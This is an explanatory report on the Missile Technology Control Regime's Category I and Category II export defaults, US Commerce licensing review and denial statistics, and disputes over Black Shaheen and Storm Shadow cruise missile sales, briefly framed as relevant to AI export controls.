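# Presumption of Denial and Case-by-Case Review: The Missile Technology Control Regime's Two Categories and AI Export Controls

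## How the MTCR sets a different default for each category

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a voluntary arrangement under which 35 governments apply common rules to exports of missiles, large drones, and the parts and know-how needed to build them. Seven governments announced it in April 1987. Its members, known as partners, use the Guidelines to judge proposed exports and the Annex to identify which items are covered. The Annex divides these items into two categories. Category I covers complete rockets and unmanned aircraft able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers, together with their major subsystems, and partners presume that they will refuse to export these items. Category II covers everything else on the list, from propellant chemicals to test equipment, and partners normally judge each sale individually, with no default answer. US officials face the same choice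 of default when deciding how to license exports of AI chips and AI models.

### License requirements, review policies and reporting duties

A government that controls exports usually begins by publishing a list of goods, software and technical information. A listing's effect on a seller depends on the accompanying rules, and people often confuse three kinds of rule.

A license requirement means that an exporter needs the government's permission before shipping. Getting permission may be routine, and the MTCR states on its website that "Export licenses are not bans". A license review policy is the standard officials use to judge an application. They may presume approval, presume denial, or presume neither and weigh the case against stated factors. A reporting duty obliges a company or a government to pass on information, and it can exist without a license requirement. For example, under the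 MTCR's Guidelines, an exporter who learns that an item not listed in the Annex is going into a delivery system for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons should notify the authorities, as far as national rules allow. The authorities then decide whether the sale needs a license.

US regulators distinguish between "license requirements" and "license review policy" in their drafting. Their Federal Register notice adding five countries to the US list of MTCR members named the two as separate matters for which the country lists serve as a reference.

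MTCR partners require export licenses for everything in the Annex, so a firm that makes rocket motor cases and a firm that makes ballistic missiles both need one. The two categories differ mainly in whether officials start from a presumption of denial. The missile maker can expect a refusal, while the maker of motor cases can expect questions about the customer.

### Origins, membership and legal standing

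The United States placed domestic controls on some missile-related materials and technologies in 1982, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime*, and then led the effort to bring in other suppliers. *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, dates the first formal talks to 1983. The participants were France, West Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States, and Canada and Japan joined later. In 1985 the seven countries reached an interim agreement that defined a nuclear-capable missile as one that could deliver at least 500 kg to a range of 300 km or more.

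The MTCR became public on April 16, 1987. The White House (1987) gave both security and commercial reasons for acting together. It argued that with common guidelines and a common list, no country would gain or lose business because its export controls differed from the others'.

The group had 22 members by mid-1992 and 32 by the end of 1998, with Russia joining in 1995 and Ukraine in 1998. Growth then nearly stopped, with South Korea joining in 2001, Bulgaria in 2004 and India in 2016. China has agreed to apply the Guidelines but is not a member, and according to NTI its application is still under review. Other governments can adopt the Guidelines without joining, and the regime recognizes Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia as having done so.

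MTCR partners make every decision by consensus, including decisions on who may join. Italy blocked India from joining in October 2015, and India joined the following June after reaching a deal with Italy. Changes to the Annex and the Guidelines also need consensus, so a single partner can keep an old threshold or default in place against the wishes of the other 34.

The MTCR, which is not a treaty, describes itself in its FAQ as "an informal political understanding" that creates no legally binding obligations and has no regime-wide system for checking compliance. Partners raise questions about each other's conduct bilaterally. The regime has no secretariat, and the French foreign ministry circulates the papers. The rules have legal force only through each partner's national law, and partners differ in how strongly they support the rules. NTI describes the United States as the most ardent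 participant because it backs them with a sanctions law.

The Guidelines also make no distinction between exports to partners and exports to other countries, and partners have affirmed that membership does not entitle a country to another partner's technology. A proposed export of a large rocket to an allied democracy therefore starts with the same presumption of denial as one to any other country. Officials consider the destination later, when they review the recipient's programs and promises.

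### The 500 kilogram and 300 kilometer line

Category I consists of the first two items in the Annex. Item 1 covers complete systems that can deliver at least 500 kg to at least 300 km: ballistic missiles, space launch vehicles, sounding rockets (which carry instruments into the upper atmosphere), cruise missiles, target drones and reconnaissance drones. Item 2 covers the major subsystems, some of which have their own thresholds. In the 1996 Annex, for instance, a rocket engine belonged in Category I if its total impulse (thrust added up over the burn) was at least 1.1 million newton-seconds. A guidance set belonged there if it could land a missile with an error of no more than 3.33 percent of the range, which is 10 km at a range of 300 km. Some subsystems could drop to Category II for a stated lesser use. For example, a guidance set for a manned aircraft could do so if the exporter supplied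 an end-use statement and kept to suitable quantities.

Category II covers everything else, including propellants, structural materials, navigation instruments, launch support equipment, test facilities, and software. Since July 1993 it has also included complete rockets and drones that can fly 300 km but carry less than 500 kg.

A single pair of range and payload numbers is harder to apply than it looks, because an operator can give up some of one for more of the other. Suppose an invented single-stage rocket has 1,000 kg of structure, 2,000 kg of propellant and an exhaust speed of 2,300 meters per second. The speed it gains is the exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of its starting mass to its final mass. Ignoring air resistance and gravity losses, its range over a flat Earth is roughly the square of that speed gain divided by the acceleration of gravity.

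- With a 1,000 kg warhead, the rocket weighs 4,000 kg at launch and 2,000 kg when the propellant runs out. It gains about 1,590 meters per second and flies about 260 km.
- With a 500 kg warhead, the masses are 3,500 kg and 1,500 kg. It gains about 1,950 meters per second and flies about 390 km.

A real rocket would fall somewhat short of both figures. Still, if a maker advertised only the heavier load, the missile would appear to stay under 300 km, even though it crosses both thresholds with a lighter one.

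The Annex tells governments to take the trade-off between range and payload into account when they review an application, and the table of contents of the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) still has an entry for the rule. The Annex handbook on the MTCR's website (2017), which the US government writes, gives the example of a launcher specified by its maker for satellites under 500 kg. If the launcher could carry more than 500 kg farther than 300 km, it would be a Category I item regardless of that specification. China accepted this reasoning in an October 1994 joint statement with the United States, agreeing to consider a missile's "inherent capability" regardless of the range and payload its maker had demonstrated or advertised.

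For fifteen years, though, the Annex did not define "range" or "payload". Richard Speier, a former US Defense Department official, reports in the Arms Control Association's *MTCR Closes Some Loopholes* (2002) that some members calculated a cruise missile's range at an inefficient altitude to argue that it met the Guidelines for export, which it would not have done at a more efficient one. Partners agreed on definitions in September 2002. Range is now the greatest distance the system can fly one way, fully fueled, on its most fuel-efficient profile. This excludes external limits, so a radio link that reaches only 200 km does not reduce a drone's range under the definition. Payload is the total mass the vehicle can carry that is not used to maintain flight.

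### The four defaults

The Guidelines run to eight short paragraphs, and the starting answers are almost all in the second.

| Proposed transfer | Starting answer | What an approval would take |
|---|---|---|
| Production facilities for Category I items | No, "until further notice" | A change of policy; no single application can succeed |
| Any other Category I item | Strong presumption to deny, whatever the purpose | A "rare" occasion and two government commitments |
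| Any Annex item, or any missile at all, that the exporting government judges to be for delivering weapons of mass destruction | Strong presumption to deny | No special test in the text |
| Every other Annex item | None, though partners promise restraint | A favorable judgment on six factors |

The ban on production facilities is the only outright prohibition, and the MTCR describes it as absolute, probably because a country that buys a factory rather than a missile can make its own missiles and sell them on. The sentence in the Guidelines covers only facilities, which the Annex defines as production equipment and its special software integrated into an installation. NTI describes the ban as covering production technology, but blueprints and training fall under a separate paragraph, in which partners promise to control design and production technology as closely as the equipment itself.

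For the rest of Category I, partners promise "particular restraint" and a strong presumption to deny, "regardless of their purpose". A civilian buyer therefore faces the same presumption as an army. This fits poorly with the opening paragraph, where partners declare that they do not mean to impede national space programs, so long as those programs could not contribute to delivering weapons of mass destruction. That condition removes most of the assurance, at least for launchers, because the MTCR itself calls the technology in a space launch vehicle "virtually identical" to that in a ballistic missile.

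A partner may approve such a transfer "only on rare occasions", and only if it meets two conditions:

- It must obtain binding undertakings from the recipient government. The recipient promises to use the item only for the stated purpose, not to modify or copy it without consent, and not to pass on the item, copies of it or anything derived from it without consent.
- It must itself take responsibility for every step needed to keep the item to its stated end use.

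The second commitment is unusual because it makes the seller's government answerable for what happens after delivery. Both conditions describe the paperwork and duties that go with an approval, but neither helps an official decide whether to approve an export. The Guidelines contain no test of what makes an occasion rare or what must be shown to overcome the presumption, and much of the later argument over Category I exports is about these two questions.

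The presumption about intended use depends on a government's judgment rather than a measurement. If a government concludes from "all available, persuasive information" that a buyer wants an item to deliver weapons of mass destruction, the presumption applies to a Category II component, and even to a short-range missile that the Annex omits. An item can therefore move from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial without any change in its specifications.

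Everything left over goes through a review with six factors. Officials consider:

- concerns about the spread of weapons of mass destruction;
- the capabilities and aims of the recipient's missile and space programs;
- how much the transfer could add to the development of a delivery system;
- the likely end use, including the recipient's assurances;
- any relevant multilateral agreements;
- the risk that terrorists will get hold of the item.

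The list doesn't weight or rank its factors, so two governments could apply it faithfully to the same sale and reach different decisions. If a transfer could contribute to a delivery system for weapons of mass destruction, the recipient government must also give assurances about use and retransfer. Partners have agreed to seek a statement from the end user too and, where possible and necessary, the right to inspect the goods after shipment.

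A system that contains a Category I item is also classified as Category I, unless that item cannot be separated, removed or duplicated. Without this rule, a seller could ship a large rocket engine inside a smaller rocket and leave the buyer to take it out. Approval to export an item also covers the minimum technology that the same user needs to install, operate, maintain and repair it.

### How the wording changed after 1987

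The U.S. Government's *Missile Technology Control Regime* (1987), the fact sheet that accompanied the regime's announcement, already contains the ban on production facilities, the strong presumption for Category I, the two conditions for approval and the rule about systems that contain a Category I item. However, it is concerned only with nuclear weapons, lists five factors instead of six, and lacks both the words "regardless of their purpose" and a presumption based on intended use.

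In July 1992 partners agreed to extend the Guidelines to missiles that could deliver chemical and biological weapons, as announced in the MTCR's *6th Plenary Meeting, Oslo, Norway* (1992). The United States put the new text into effect on January 7, 1993. The U.S. Government's *Missile Technology Control Regime* (1993) contains both additions, the "regardless of their purpose" wording and the presumption about intended use. The Oslo announcement gives no reason for adding the presumption, but the wider scope suggests one. Partners had chosen 500 kg to identify nuclear-capable missiles, and a chemical or biological payload can weigh far less, so a size threshold alone would have missed many of the missiles that now worried them.

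The phrase about purpose also settled an ambiguity in the 1987 text, under which a government could have argued that a rocket for a civilian space agency deserved a more favorable default than a weapon. After 1993, governments could still consider that argument when reviewing an export, but the default was the same whatever the rocket's purpose.

The sixth factor, on terrorism, is harder to date. It is not in the 1993 text, and in September 2002, a year after the attacks of September 11, partners agreed only to "further study" possible changes to the Guidelines on the subject, according to the MTCR's *Press Release 27 September 2002* (2002). Partners therefore added it after that meeting but before the 2017 handbook, which includes it in its reprint of the Guidelines. They could plausibly have done so at the September 2003 plenary, where they amended the Guidelines and repeated their aim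 of keeping missile technology from terrorists. But the only amendment that the MTCR's *Press Statement September 26, 2003* (2003) reports is the one on "catch-all" controls, which let a government require a license for an unlisted item that may be going to a missile program.

### The presumption is part of case-by-case review

The first paragraph of the MTCR Guidelines commits partners to consider all Annex transfers "on a case-by-case basis", in both categories. People who work with these rules often shorten them to a strong presumption of denial for Category I and case-by-case evaluation for Category II. The *Deemed Exports FAQs* does this too. It comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that licenses exports with both civilian and military uses. The summary is a fair guide to what an applicant should expect, but it is misleading as an account of the Guidelines because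 it suggests that only Category II transfers are considered case by case.

A Category I application still gets a review. Officials look at the buyer, the end use and the assurances, and they apply the same six factors as they would to a Category II item such as propellant. The presumption changes how strong the case for approval must be. If the reasons for and against a sale are about even, an official in an ordinary Category II review could reasonably approve or deny it. Under a strong presumption of denial, the official would deny it, and would probably still deny it if the reasons in favor were only slightly better.

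In its questions and answers, the MTCR calls the Category I presumption of denial "unconditional." The sensible reading is that the presumption applies whatever the purpose of the sale, not that nothing can overcome it, because the same sentence allows for licenses on rare occasions. Christopher Ford, a former US State Department official, relied on the difference between a presumption and a prohibition when he defended drone exports in New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*.

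Category II also leans slightly toward restraint. Partners promise restraint over every item in the Annex, and "particular restraint" over Category I. In its own summary, the MTCR says partners have "greater flexibility" with Category II, which falls well short of a presumption in favor of the sale. National licensing rules determine what that flexibility means in practice. In the United States, the Commerce Department approves Category II exports only after a case-by-case review.

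### Who decides, and what partners tell one another

The paragraph that contains the presumption ends by leaving the decision to "the sole and sovereign judgement of the Government". The MTCR takes no licensing decisions as a group, so a partner can approve a Category I sale without the others' consent. If it interprets "rare occasions" generously, the others can complain but cannot overrule it. The presumption is in effect a promise by each government about its own conduct, and each government judges for itself whether it has kept it.

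Partners have one way to hold each other to a refusal. They notify one another when they deny an export, and a "no-undercut" policy discourages the others from making the sale. Accounts differ on how strong this policy is. According to the MTCR, a partner must consult before it considers exporting an item that another partner has denied. The U.S. Department of Commerce describes a commitment to honor other members' denials, and the Arms Control Association similarly describes the policy as a way to stop one member from filling an order that another has refused. If the MTCR's wording is accurate, a partner could consult, hear the objections and sell anyway.

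The policy covers denials in both categories but not approvals. For approvals, the published Guidelines call only for partners to exchange relevant information "as necessary and appropriate". They do not require partners to announce a Category I sale in advance, so any such notice rests on practice outside the published text.

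## How Category II applications are reviewed in the United States

A US company that wants to export a Category II item usually applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. Kerr and Casey explain in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* that Commerce licenses dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses, while the State Department licenses munitions. Most complete missiles and military drones therefore go to State, whichever category they belong to. BIS mainly reviews the materials, components and machines that could help someone build a missile or drone.

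### From order to application

Suppose a US maker of reinforced silicon-carbide composites receives an order from a furnace builder in Malaysia. The composites withstand extreme heat, so they are useful in both furnaces and missiles. According to BIS's *Export administration regulations*, BIS added the composites to the US control list because MTCR partners worried about their use in re-entry vehicles, nose tips and rocket nozzle flaps. Under the rules in BIS's *Missile technology*, the company needs a license to send them anywhere except Australia, Canada or the United Kingdom.

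In its *Missile Technology FAQs*, BIS advises applicants to send technical specifications and evidence that the buyer's business is legitimate. If the item is going to a missile or launch vehicle project, they should also give the vehicle's maximum range and payload. BIS may return an application without a decision ("returned without action") if it has too little information.

Officials may also want a promise from the buyer's government. In the early 2000s the State Department obtained these promises, called Missile Technology Assurances, which could take more than 30 days. Their terms matched the undertakings that the MTCR's Guidelines require for Category I exports. If the United States required an assurance and didn't get it, BIS generally denied the application.

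BIS then asks other agencies for information and recommendations. Its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023* lists the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and the intelligence community. A BIS unit that gathers information on foreign buyers contributed to 629 of the roughly 38,000 applications BIS processed that year. BIS visits buyers before a decision even less often. Its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* counts 1,840 checks on foreign recipients, only 54 of them before shipment. Officials therefore decide nearly every case from paperwork and intelligence.

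### The "material contribution" test

The reviewers must decide whether the sale would make "a material contribution to the proliferation of missiles". If they conclude it would, BIS denies the license. The regulation does not define "material". It lists factors that resemble the MTCR's six, but adds the importing country's nonproliferation credentials and whether the parties had already signed a contract.

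In the furnace builder's case, an order for flat tiles in ordinary quantities would add little to any missile program. An order for blanks shaped like nose tips, from a company that also supplies a rocket laboratory, could add a great deal, even though the material and its control list entry are the same.

Officials have wide discretion in deciding whether an export would make a material contribution, but as the rule is worded, they must deny the application if they find that it would. A strong presumption of denial, by contrast, allows rare exceptions for risky exports. The regulation applies the material contribution test to every missile-technology item on Commerce's list. It does not mention a presumption of denial for Category I, which Commerce states in its annual reports.

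The regulation also defines "missiles" by the Category I thresholds of 500 kg and 300 km. Read literally, the test would not cover a composite for a 300 km missile with a 200 kg warhead, although separate BIS end-use controls can apply to such a sale.

Missile concerns can also lead to the denial of an application for an item that BIS controls for other reasons. In BIS's FAQs, one firm asks why it lost a machine tool sale on missile grounds when the tool was not on the missile technology list. BIS answers that officials can review any application for every proliferation concern, and that they had found a material contribution to missile proliferation in this case. Another firm asks about selling a gear-making machine to a tank and cannon factory in China. BIS replies that its end-use controls do not cover conventional arms, so the firm needs to find out whether the factory also does missile,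 nuclear, chemical or biological weapons work.

### Different defaults for different buyers

The United States reviews Category II applications case by case, but its rules favor some goods and disfavor some destinations. BIS considers applications "favorably" if they are for navigation equipment or certain jet engines going into manned aircraft, satellites, land vehicles or ships, in quantities suitable for spare parts. It has a policy of denying applications for Russia and Belarus, except those for civil space cooperation with the United States, which it reviews case by case.

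For China, officials apply the material contribution test and then a second set of rules, under which BIS generally approves exports to civilian users for civilian purposes and presumes denial if an item would materially help China's weapons systems. For missile-related items, a 1998 law also requires the government to certify to Congress that the export will not harm the US space launch industry or measurably improve China's missile or launch capabilities. Some aircraft uses are exempt. The president delegated certification to the secretary of commerce in 2009, and BIS warns exporters that it can take several months.

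An application to export a single Category II composite can therefore receive a neutral review for Malaysia, a conditional presumption of denial for China, and a near-certain refusal for Russia. US law adds these distinctions between countries, which the MTCR's Guidelines do not make.

### When agencies disagree

Commerce, Defense, Energy and State may disagree about an application. An interagency Operating Committee run by BIS tries to settle these disputes, and unresolved ones can go to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, made up of officials at the assistant secretary level. In fiscal 2023, the Operating Committee reviewed 614 cases and 45 went on to the higher committee, according to BIS. These figures cover all BIS licenses, not just those for missile technology. Fewer than 2 in every 100 applications reached the Operating Committee, so the agencies settled nearly all of them at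 the working level.

### The licensing record

The Department of Commerce used to publish separate counts for missile technology in its yearly reports on foreign policy controls. The table covers eight fiscal years, which run from October through September. Figures for the first, fiscal 1998, come from the department's *Missile Technology*, and those for the last, fiscal 2012, come from its *2013 Report on Foreign Policy-Based Export Controls* (2013). The percentages are denials as a share of all applications approved, denied or returned.

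| Fiscal year | Approved | Denied | Returned without action | Share denied | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 627 | 9 | 27 | 1.4% | $2.3 billion (all received) |
| 2000 | 717 | 46 | 139 | 5.1% | $815 million (all received) |
| 2001 | 925 | 61 | 125 | 5.5% | $1.7 billion (all received) |
| 2002 | 775 | 93 | 193 | 8.8% | $1.57 billion (approved) |
| 2005 | 793 | 5 | 31 | 0.6% | $2.1 billion (approved) |
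| 2006 | 770 | 6 | 41 | 0.7% | $925 million (approved) |
| 2011 | 818 | 9 | 37 | 1.0% | $2.6 billion (approved) |
| 2012 | 1,064 | 11 | 51 | 1.0% | $2.2 billion (approved) |

A change in counting probably explains part of the drop in denials after 2002. The Department of Commerce's *Missile Technology* (2001) notes that about a third of the fiscal 2000 applications were for goods on no control list. By fiscal 2005, Commerce was reporting separately on cases in which an exporter needed a license only because of a suspected missile use. The department's *Missile Technology Controls* (2006) lists 101 of these cases as approved, 35 as denied and 176 as returned, a denial rate of 11 percent. Adding these cases to those for listed items raises that year's denial rate from 0.6 to 3.5 percent.

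The dollar values mostly reflect expensive aircraft navigation units and sales to friendly countries. Two applications for the United Kingdom made up $1.1 billion of the fiscal 2005 total. In fiscal 2002, the Department of Commerce approved $1.51 billion of exports to members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. The other 362 approvals that year totaled only about $60 million. Refusing an export to a non-member usually costs little in export revenue, though it may matter to the company concerned.

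More recent BIS figures cover licenses of every kind. In fiscal 2023, BIS approved 85 percent of applications, returned 13 percent and denied 2 percent, taking 38 days on average. In calendar year 2025, it processed about 30,500 applications and took 62 days on average, compared with 60 the year before and a statutory benchmark of 90. BIS attributes some of the 2025 delay to a 43-day government shutdown. BIS's *The Third USML to CCL Regulatory Change* (2020) reports an approval rate of 88.3 percent for "Missiles and Explosives" between July 2014 and August 2020. This figure does not continue the earlier missile series, because it covers military items that moved from the State Department's list to Commerce's.

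### Applications that nobody files

Commerce gives two explanations for the 1 percent denial rate, other than lenient review, in both the 2013 report and its *2012 Report on Foreign Policy-Based Export Controls* (2012). Exporters generally do not pursue sales that they expect officials to reject, and most of the applications they file are for harmless buyers and uses. Commerce's earlier reports added that exporters learned what to expect from "informal discussions", so the denial rate leaves out some refusals that officials make in conversation before an application is filed.

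The presumption used in review seems to affect how many exporters apply. Until March 2000, the Department of Commerce had a policy of denying licenses for unlisted goods going to certain Indian and Pakistani organizations. It then switched to a presumption of approval but kept the license requirement. Applications for missile-related exports doubled, from 469 in fiscal 1999 to 942 in fiscal 2000, and Commerce attributed the increase partly to the new policy. Many exporters had presumably not applied before because they expected to be denied.

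Companies should be least likely to apply for Category I licenses, where the expected answer is clearest. In BXA's *Missile Technology* (2002), the agency, which was renamed BIS later that year, states that it "rarely approves licenses" for Category I exports, but it gives no number. Commerce handles only the manufacturing equipment in Category I, so this statement doesn't show how often the State Department approves complete missiles or drones. The annual counts combine the two categories, so they can't be used to compare approval rates under the two defaults. Even with separate counts, a strict presumption of denial might produce few denials simply because few companies would apply.

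The totals also do not show why an application was returned without action. It may have lacked information, or the exporter may not have needed a license. BIS can attach conditions to a license, but the tables count a tightly restricted approval the same as an unrestricted one.

### Why one country's refusal depends on the others

Suppose BIS denies the silicon-carbide order because it has learned that the furnace builder supplies a missile program. If a French or Japanese firm then fills the order, the US company loses a sale and the missile program still gets the material. The MTCR's "no-undercut" policy is meant to prevent this. According to BIS, the policy covers exports of the same or similar items to the same buyer.

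Commerce's earlier annual reports suggest that partners must consult about such a sale but need not refuse it. Commerce uses the word "honor" in these reports, but its definition of the policy describes only a duty to consult before approving an "essentially identical" export.

Category II depends on this commitment more than Category I does. If every partner presumes denial for a large rocket, a buyer refused by one government will probably get the same answer from the next, even if the two governments never speak. Category II has no shared default, so two governments can weigh the same composite sale in good faith and disagree, and they may also have different intelligence about the buyer. The second government at least learns from the notice that the first one found a problem.

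The commitment has several gaps:

- It applies to the same end user, so a front company with a new name could escape it until someone makes the connection.
- It does not cover denials of unlisted items under end-use controls, although BIS says that many countries take these into account in practice.
- It does not bind suppliers outside the regime. In its 2013 list of countries that follow the Guidelines unilaterally, Commerce named India and Israel, but China was not on it.
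- A sale that an exporter abandons after an informal warning produces no denial, and so nothing for partners to consult about. Partners do exchange other information on suspicious buyers, which may fill some of this gap.

### Speed, predictability and judgment

In comments that BXA summarized in its 2002 report, Sartomer, a US maker of a resin used in solid rocket propellant, said that US controls gave foreign producers an unfair advantage and objected to "repetitive interagency referral" of its applications. It asked for license renewals, an exception for samples, and authority for BXA to decide more cases alone. It also wanted a broader no-undercut policy, saying that it was losing business because of differences between national systems.

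The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* reports that exporters, allies and nonproliferation advocates have variously called the wider export control system too restrictive, not restrictive enough, cumbersome and inefficient. In January 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, put US programs for protecting critical technologies on its "high-risk" list, citing poor coordination among other problems.

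The main argument for open-ended review is that officials can use information that does not fit on a control list. A list describes goods, and partners change it only by consensus. It cannot record that a furnace builder took on a missile laboratory as a customer last month, and governments may be unwilling to publish the intelligence behind such a finding. The Department of Commerce's *Missile Technology Controls* (2007) describes a criminal case that shows why the customer matters. Fiber Materials, a company in Maine, exported a control panel for a press that makes heat-resistant carbon parts. The buyer was an Indian defense laboratory working on the Agni, a nuclear-capable ballistic missile. The company had not obtained a license, so reviewers had no chance to stop the sale.

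The complaint about unpredictability is weaker than it first appears, because Commerce approved about 94 percent of the missile-technology applications it closed in fiscal 2012. Most applicants could be fairly confident of the result. The outcome is uncertain mainly for sales to riskier destinations, where officials have the most reason to look closely. The complaint about delay is harder to dismiss, since an average of 60 days can include much longer waits for government assurances or a China certification. But Sartomer's proposals would mostly speed up routine business, and BIS could renew licenses for known customers quickly while still examining new customers from scratch.

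## Cruise missile sales and other Category I exports before 2020

Licensing totals contain little information about Category I, so individual sales are better evidence of how governments treat it. Partners argued for years about the Black Shaheen, a cruise missile that France and Britain supplied to the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The two governments claimed that the missile fell below the Category I threshold, not that the sale was one of the "rare occasions" on which the Guidelines allow a Category I export.

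### The French offer to the Emirates

The Black Shaheen was developed from the Apache, a French missile that aircraft launch at a distance from the target. Before the sale, Douglas Barrie reported in Flight International that people close to several MTCR governments thought the proposed missile might break the rules, "at least in spirit". They worried that, because the Apache was modular, a version sold as a short-range weapon could be turned into a longer-range one.

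The British company GEC-Marconi was competing for the same order with a design called Centaur. The UK Ministry of Defence rejected the first version because officials believed a buyer could too easily increase its range, but later approved a revised one.

According to Barrie, France would have to ask its partners for a one-off approval if the missile broke the Category I limits. The published Guidelines contain no such procedure.

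Keith Payne, a defense analyst, described the French position in a 1998 working paper for the Rumsfeld Commission, which assessed missile threats for the US Congress. French officials said that the export version of the Apache carried 520 kg of submunitions for 140 km, far short of the 300 km threshold. Payne replied that an aircraft might release it high enough for it to fly 300 km, or that a buyer could extend its range by reducing the payload. The altitude argument is stronger, because a buyer could remove only 20 kg before the payload fell below the 500 kg threshold for Category I.

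The missile that the UAE eventually bought, the Black Shaheen, flew much farther than 140 km. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, describes the sale in Arms Control Wonk's *Storm Shadow, Saudi & the MTCR* (2011). France announced it in 1998. The Black Shaheen was an export version of a successor to the Apache that France and Britain had developed together, which the British call Storm Shadow and the French call SCALP-EG. The trade press usually treated the sale as French, but Lewis believed that both governments had to agree to it.

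British ministers described Britain's role as supplying France with parts of the missile. According to Hansard (1999), the official record of Parliament, the trade minister Michael Wills said on January 12, 1999, that Britain had issued no license for the missile or its sub-assemblies but expected to license sub-assemblies to France, "subject to the agreement and implementation of suitable technical safeguards". In December 1999 his successor, Kim Howells, told Parliament that the position had not changed, according to Hansard. Neither minister mentioned the MTCR or explained the safeguards. The Centaur decision suggests that the safeguards were meant to stop the buyer from extending the missile's range.

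### Two ways to measure range

The United States objected that the Black Shaheen could carry a 500 kg payload more than 300 km and so fell under the strong presumption of denial. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, France and Britain calculated the range at sea level and got less than 300 km, while the United States calculated it at altitude and got more than 400 km.

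Both figures could be correct. A cruise missile burns more fuel per kilometer near the ground, where denser air creates more drag, and the published figures for the missile family vary accordingly. Several of the figures in the table come from *More Saudi/Storm Shadow/MTCR* by Lewis, who collected them from readers and official documents.

| Missile | Who gave the figure | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Apache, export version | French officials | 140 km |
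| Black Shaheen | France and Britain, at sea level | Under 300 km |
| Black Shaheen | United States, at altitude | Over 400 km |
| Storm Shadow/SCALP-EG | MBDA, the manufacturer | More than 250 km |
| Storm Shadow/SCALP-EG | French Senate document | 400 km at most |
| Storm Shadow/SCALP-EG | US Air Force intelligence | 480 km |

US congressional auditors pointed out in GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2004) that cruise missiles can fly low to stay beneath radar, so the shorter sea-level range may be closer to what a pilot would get in some attacks. But the altitude figure fits better with the "inherent capability" standard that the United States and China had agreed on in 1994.

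The altitude at which range was measured determined how the Guidelines treated the Black Shaheen. If its range was measured at high altitude, the missile faced a presumption of denial, the strictest default in the Guidelines short of a ban. At sea level its range was 290 km, which put it in neither category under the definitions that a British minister gave Parliament (Hansard, 1996), so no default applied unless the seller believed that the UAE wanted the missile to deliver weapons of mass destruction.

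France and Britain went ahead with the sale. The United States then pressed for a definition of range based on the most fuel-efficient flight profile, which partners adopted in 2002. The full-range Storm Shadow almost certainly exceeds 300 km under that definition. The Black Shaheen is harder to classify because MBDA reportedly gave it less fuel, and Lewis described its category as still contested. US Air Force intelligence nevertheless put its range at about 400 km.

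GAO found in 2004 that, despite the new definition, partners still disagreed over whether a buyer could modify particular missiles to fly farther. Partners had also raised questions about BrahMos, a cruise missile that Russia was developing with India, which was not yet a partner. Its makers give its range as 290 km. In 2011 Arms Control Wonk quoted a Russian general, Anatoly Mazurkevich, as saying that Moscow was "not keen" to sell BrahMos to other countries, partly because a buyer could easily extend its range.

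### The Saudi purchase

Saudi Arabia wanted a missile from the same family. Lewis reconstructed the deal largely from Barrie's later reporting in Aviation Week. By January 2005, the press was reporting that Saudi officials were looking for a cruise missile that could hit land targets from outside the range of regional air defenses. In mid-2006 Britain agreed to upgrade the kingdom's Tornado strike aircraft, and that October British officials told their US counterparts that the package would probably include Storm Shadows similar to those in the UAE. British and US officials met again before May 2007, but Lewis could not establish whether Washington agreed.

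The United States had opposed the Black Shaheen sale, but Barrie reported an expectation that the missile's configuration "might form an acceptable baseline" for further exports and meet US concerns. By then, Britain had accepted the 2002 definition and could no longer rely on the sea-level calculation. It needed either a missile with a range under 300 km at its most efficient altitude or a case for a rare exception. When Lewis wrote in 2011, neither Britain nor Saudi Arabia had confirmed the Saudi sale.

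In February 2008, the leaders of the Senate and House foreign affairs committees wrote to Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, asking the administration to consult them before any approval of Storm Shadows for Saudi Arabia.

A leaked US diplomatic cable, which Lewis discussed in Arms Control Wonk's *Saudi Storm Shadow Sale Confirmed* (2012), confirmed the sale. In October 2009 the commander of the Saudi air force, Lieutenant General Abdulrahman al-Faisal, told US officials that the kingdom would be acquiring the Storm Shadow from Britain. He was using the British sale to press for the SLAM-ER, a shorter-range American missile that the United States had already supplied to South Korea. "Britain, France, and others are giving us everything we want," al-Faisal said. As far as Lewis could tell, the United States still did not offer the SLAM-ER. Its restraint may have lost Boeing a sale, but Saudi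 Arabia still got a longer-range missile from Britain.

Defaiya's *Saudi Arabia Buys MBDA Missiles* (2010) cited industry sources as saying that a contract had been signed. In a later parliamentary answer, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the British government described an export license dated December 5, 2013, with BAE Systems as the exporter and Saudi Arabia as the end user. It was an open license, which allows repeated shipments. In another answer on Parallel Parliament, the government said it did not hold data on how many weapons had gone to Saudi Arabia under this license and two others.

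Britain was more open about supplying the missile to Ukraine. Jennings reported in *Ukraine conflict* that the defense secretary, Ben Wallace, announced the donation in the House of Commons on May 11, 2023, and said it would help Ukrainian forces push back the Russians. According to de Vries (2026), in *Britain Cleared Storm Shadow Production Technology for Ukraine*, Britain went further on August 24, 2026, and authorized MBDA to release classified information so that Ukraine could assemble the missile itself.

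That decision comes close to what the Guidelines ban, which is the export of Category I production facilities, with no exception for partners such as Ukraine. But the ban does not cover technical information, so it would apply only if Britain or France also supplied the production facility.

### US exports to allies

The United States also exported long-range weapons. GAO counted 37 agreements between fiscal 1998 and fiscal 2002 under which the Defense Department transferred more than 500 cruise missiles and related items. They included Tomahawks, which strike targets on land, and Harpoons, which mainly strike ships. About 30 percent of the cruise missile transfers went to countries outside the MTCR. GAO did not sort the missiles by category, so the total is not a count of exceptions to the presumption of denial.

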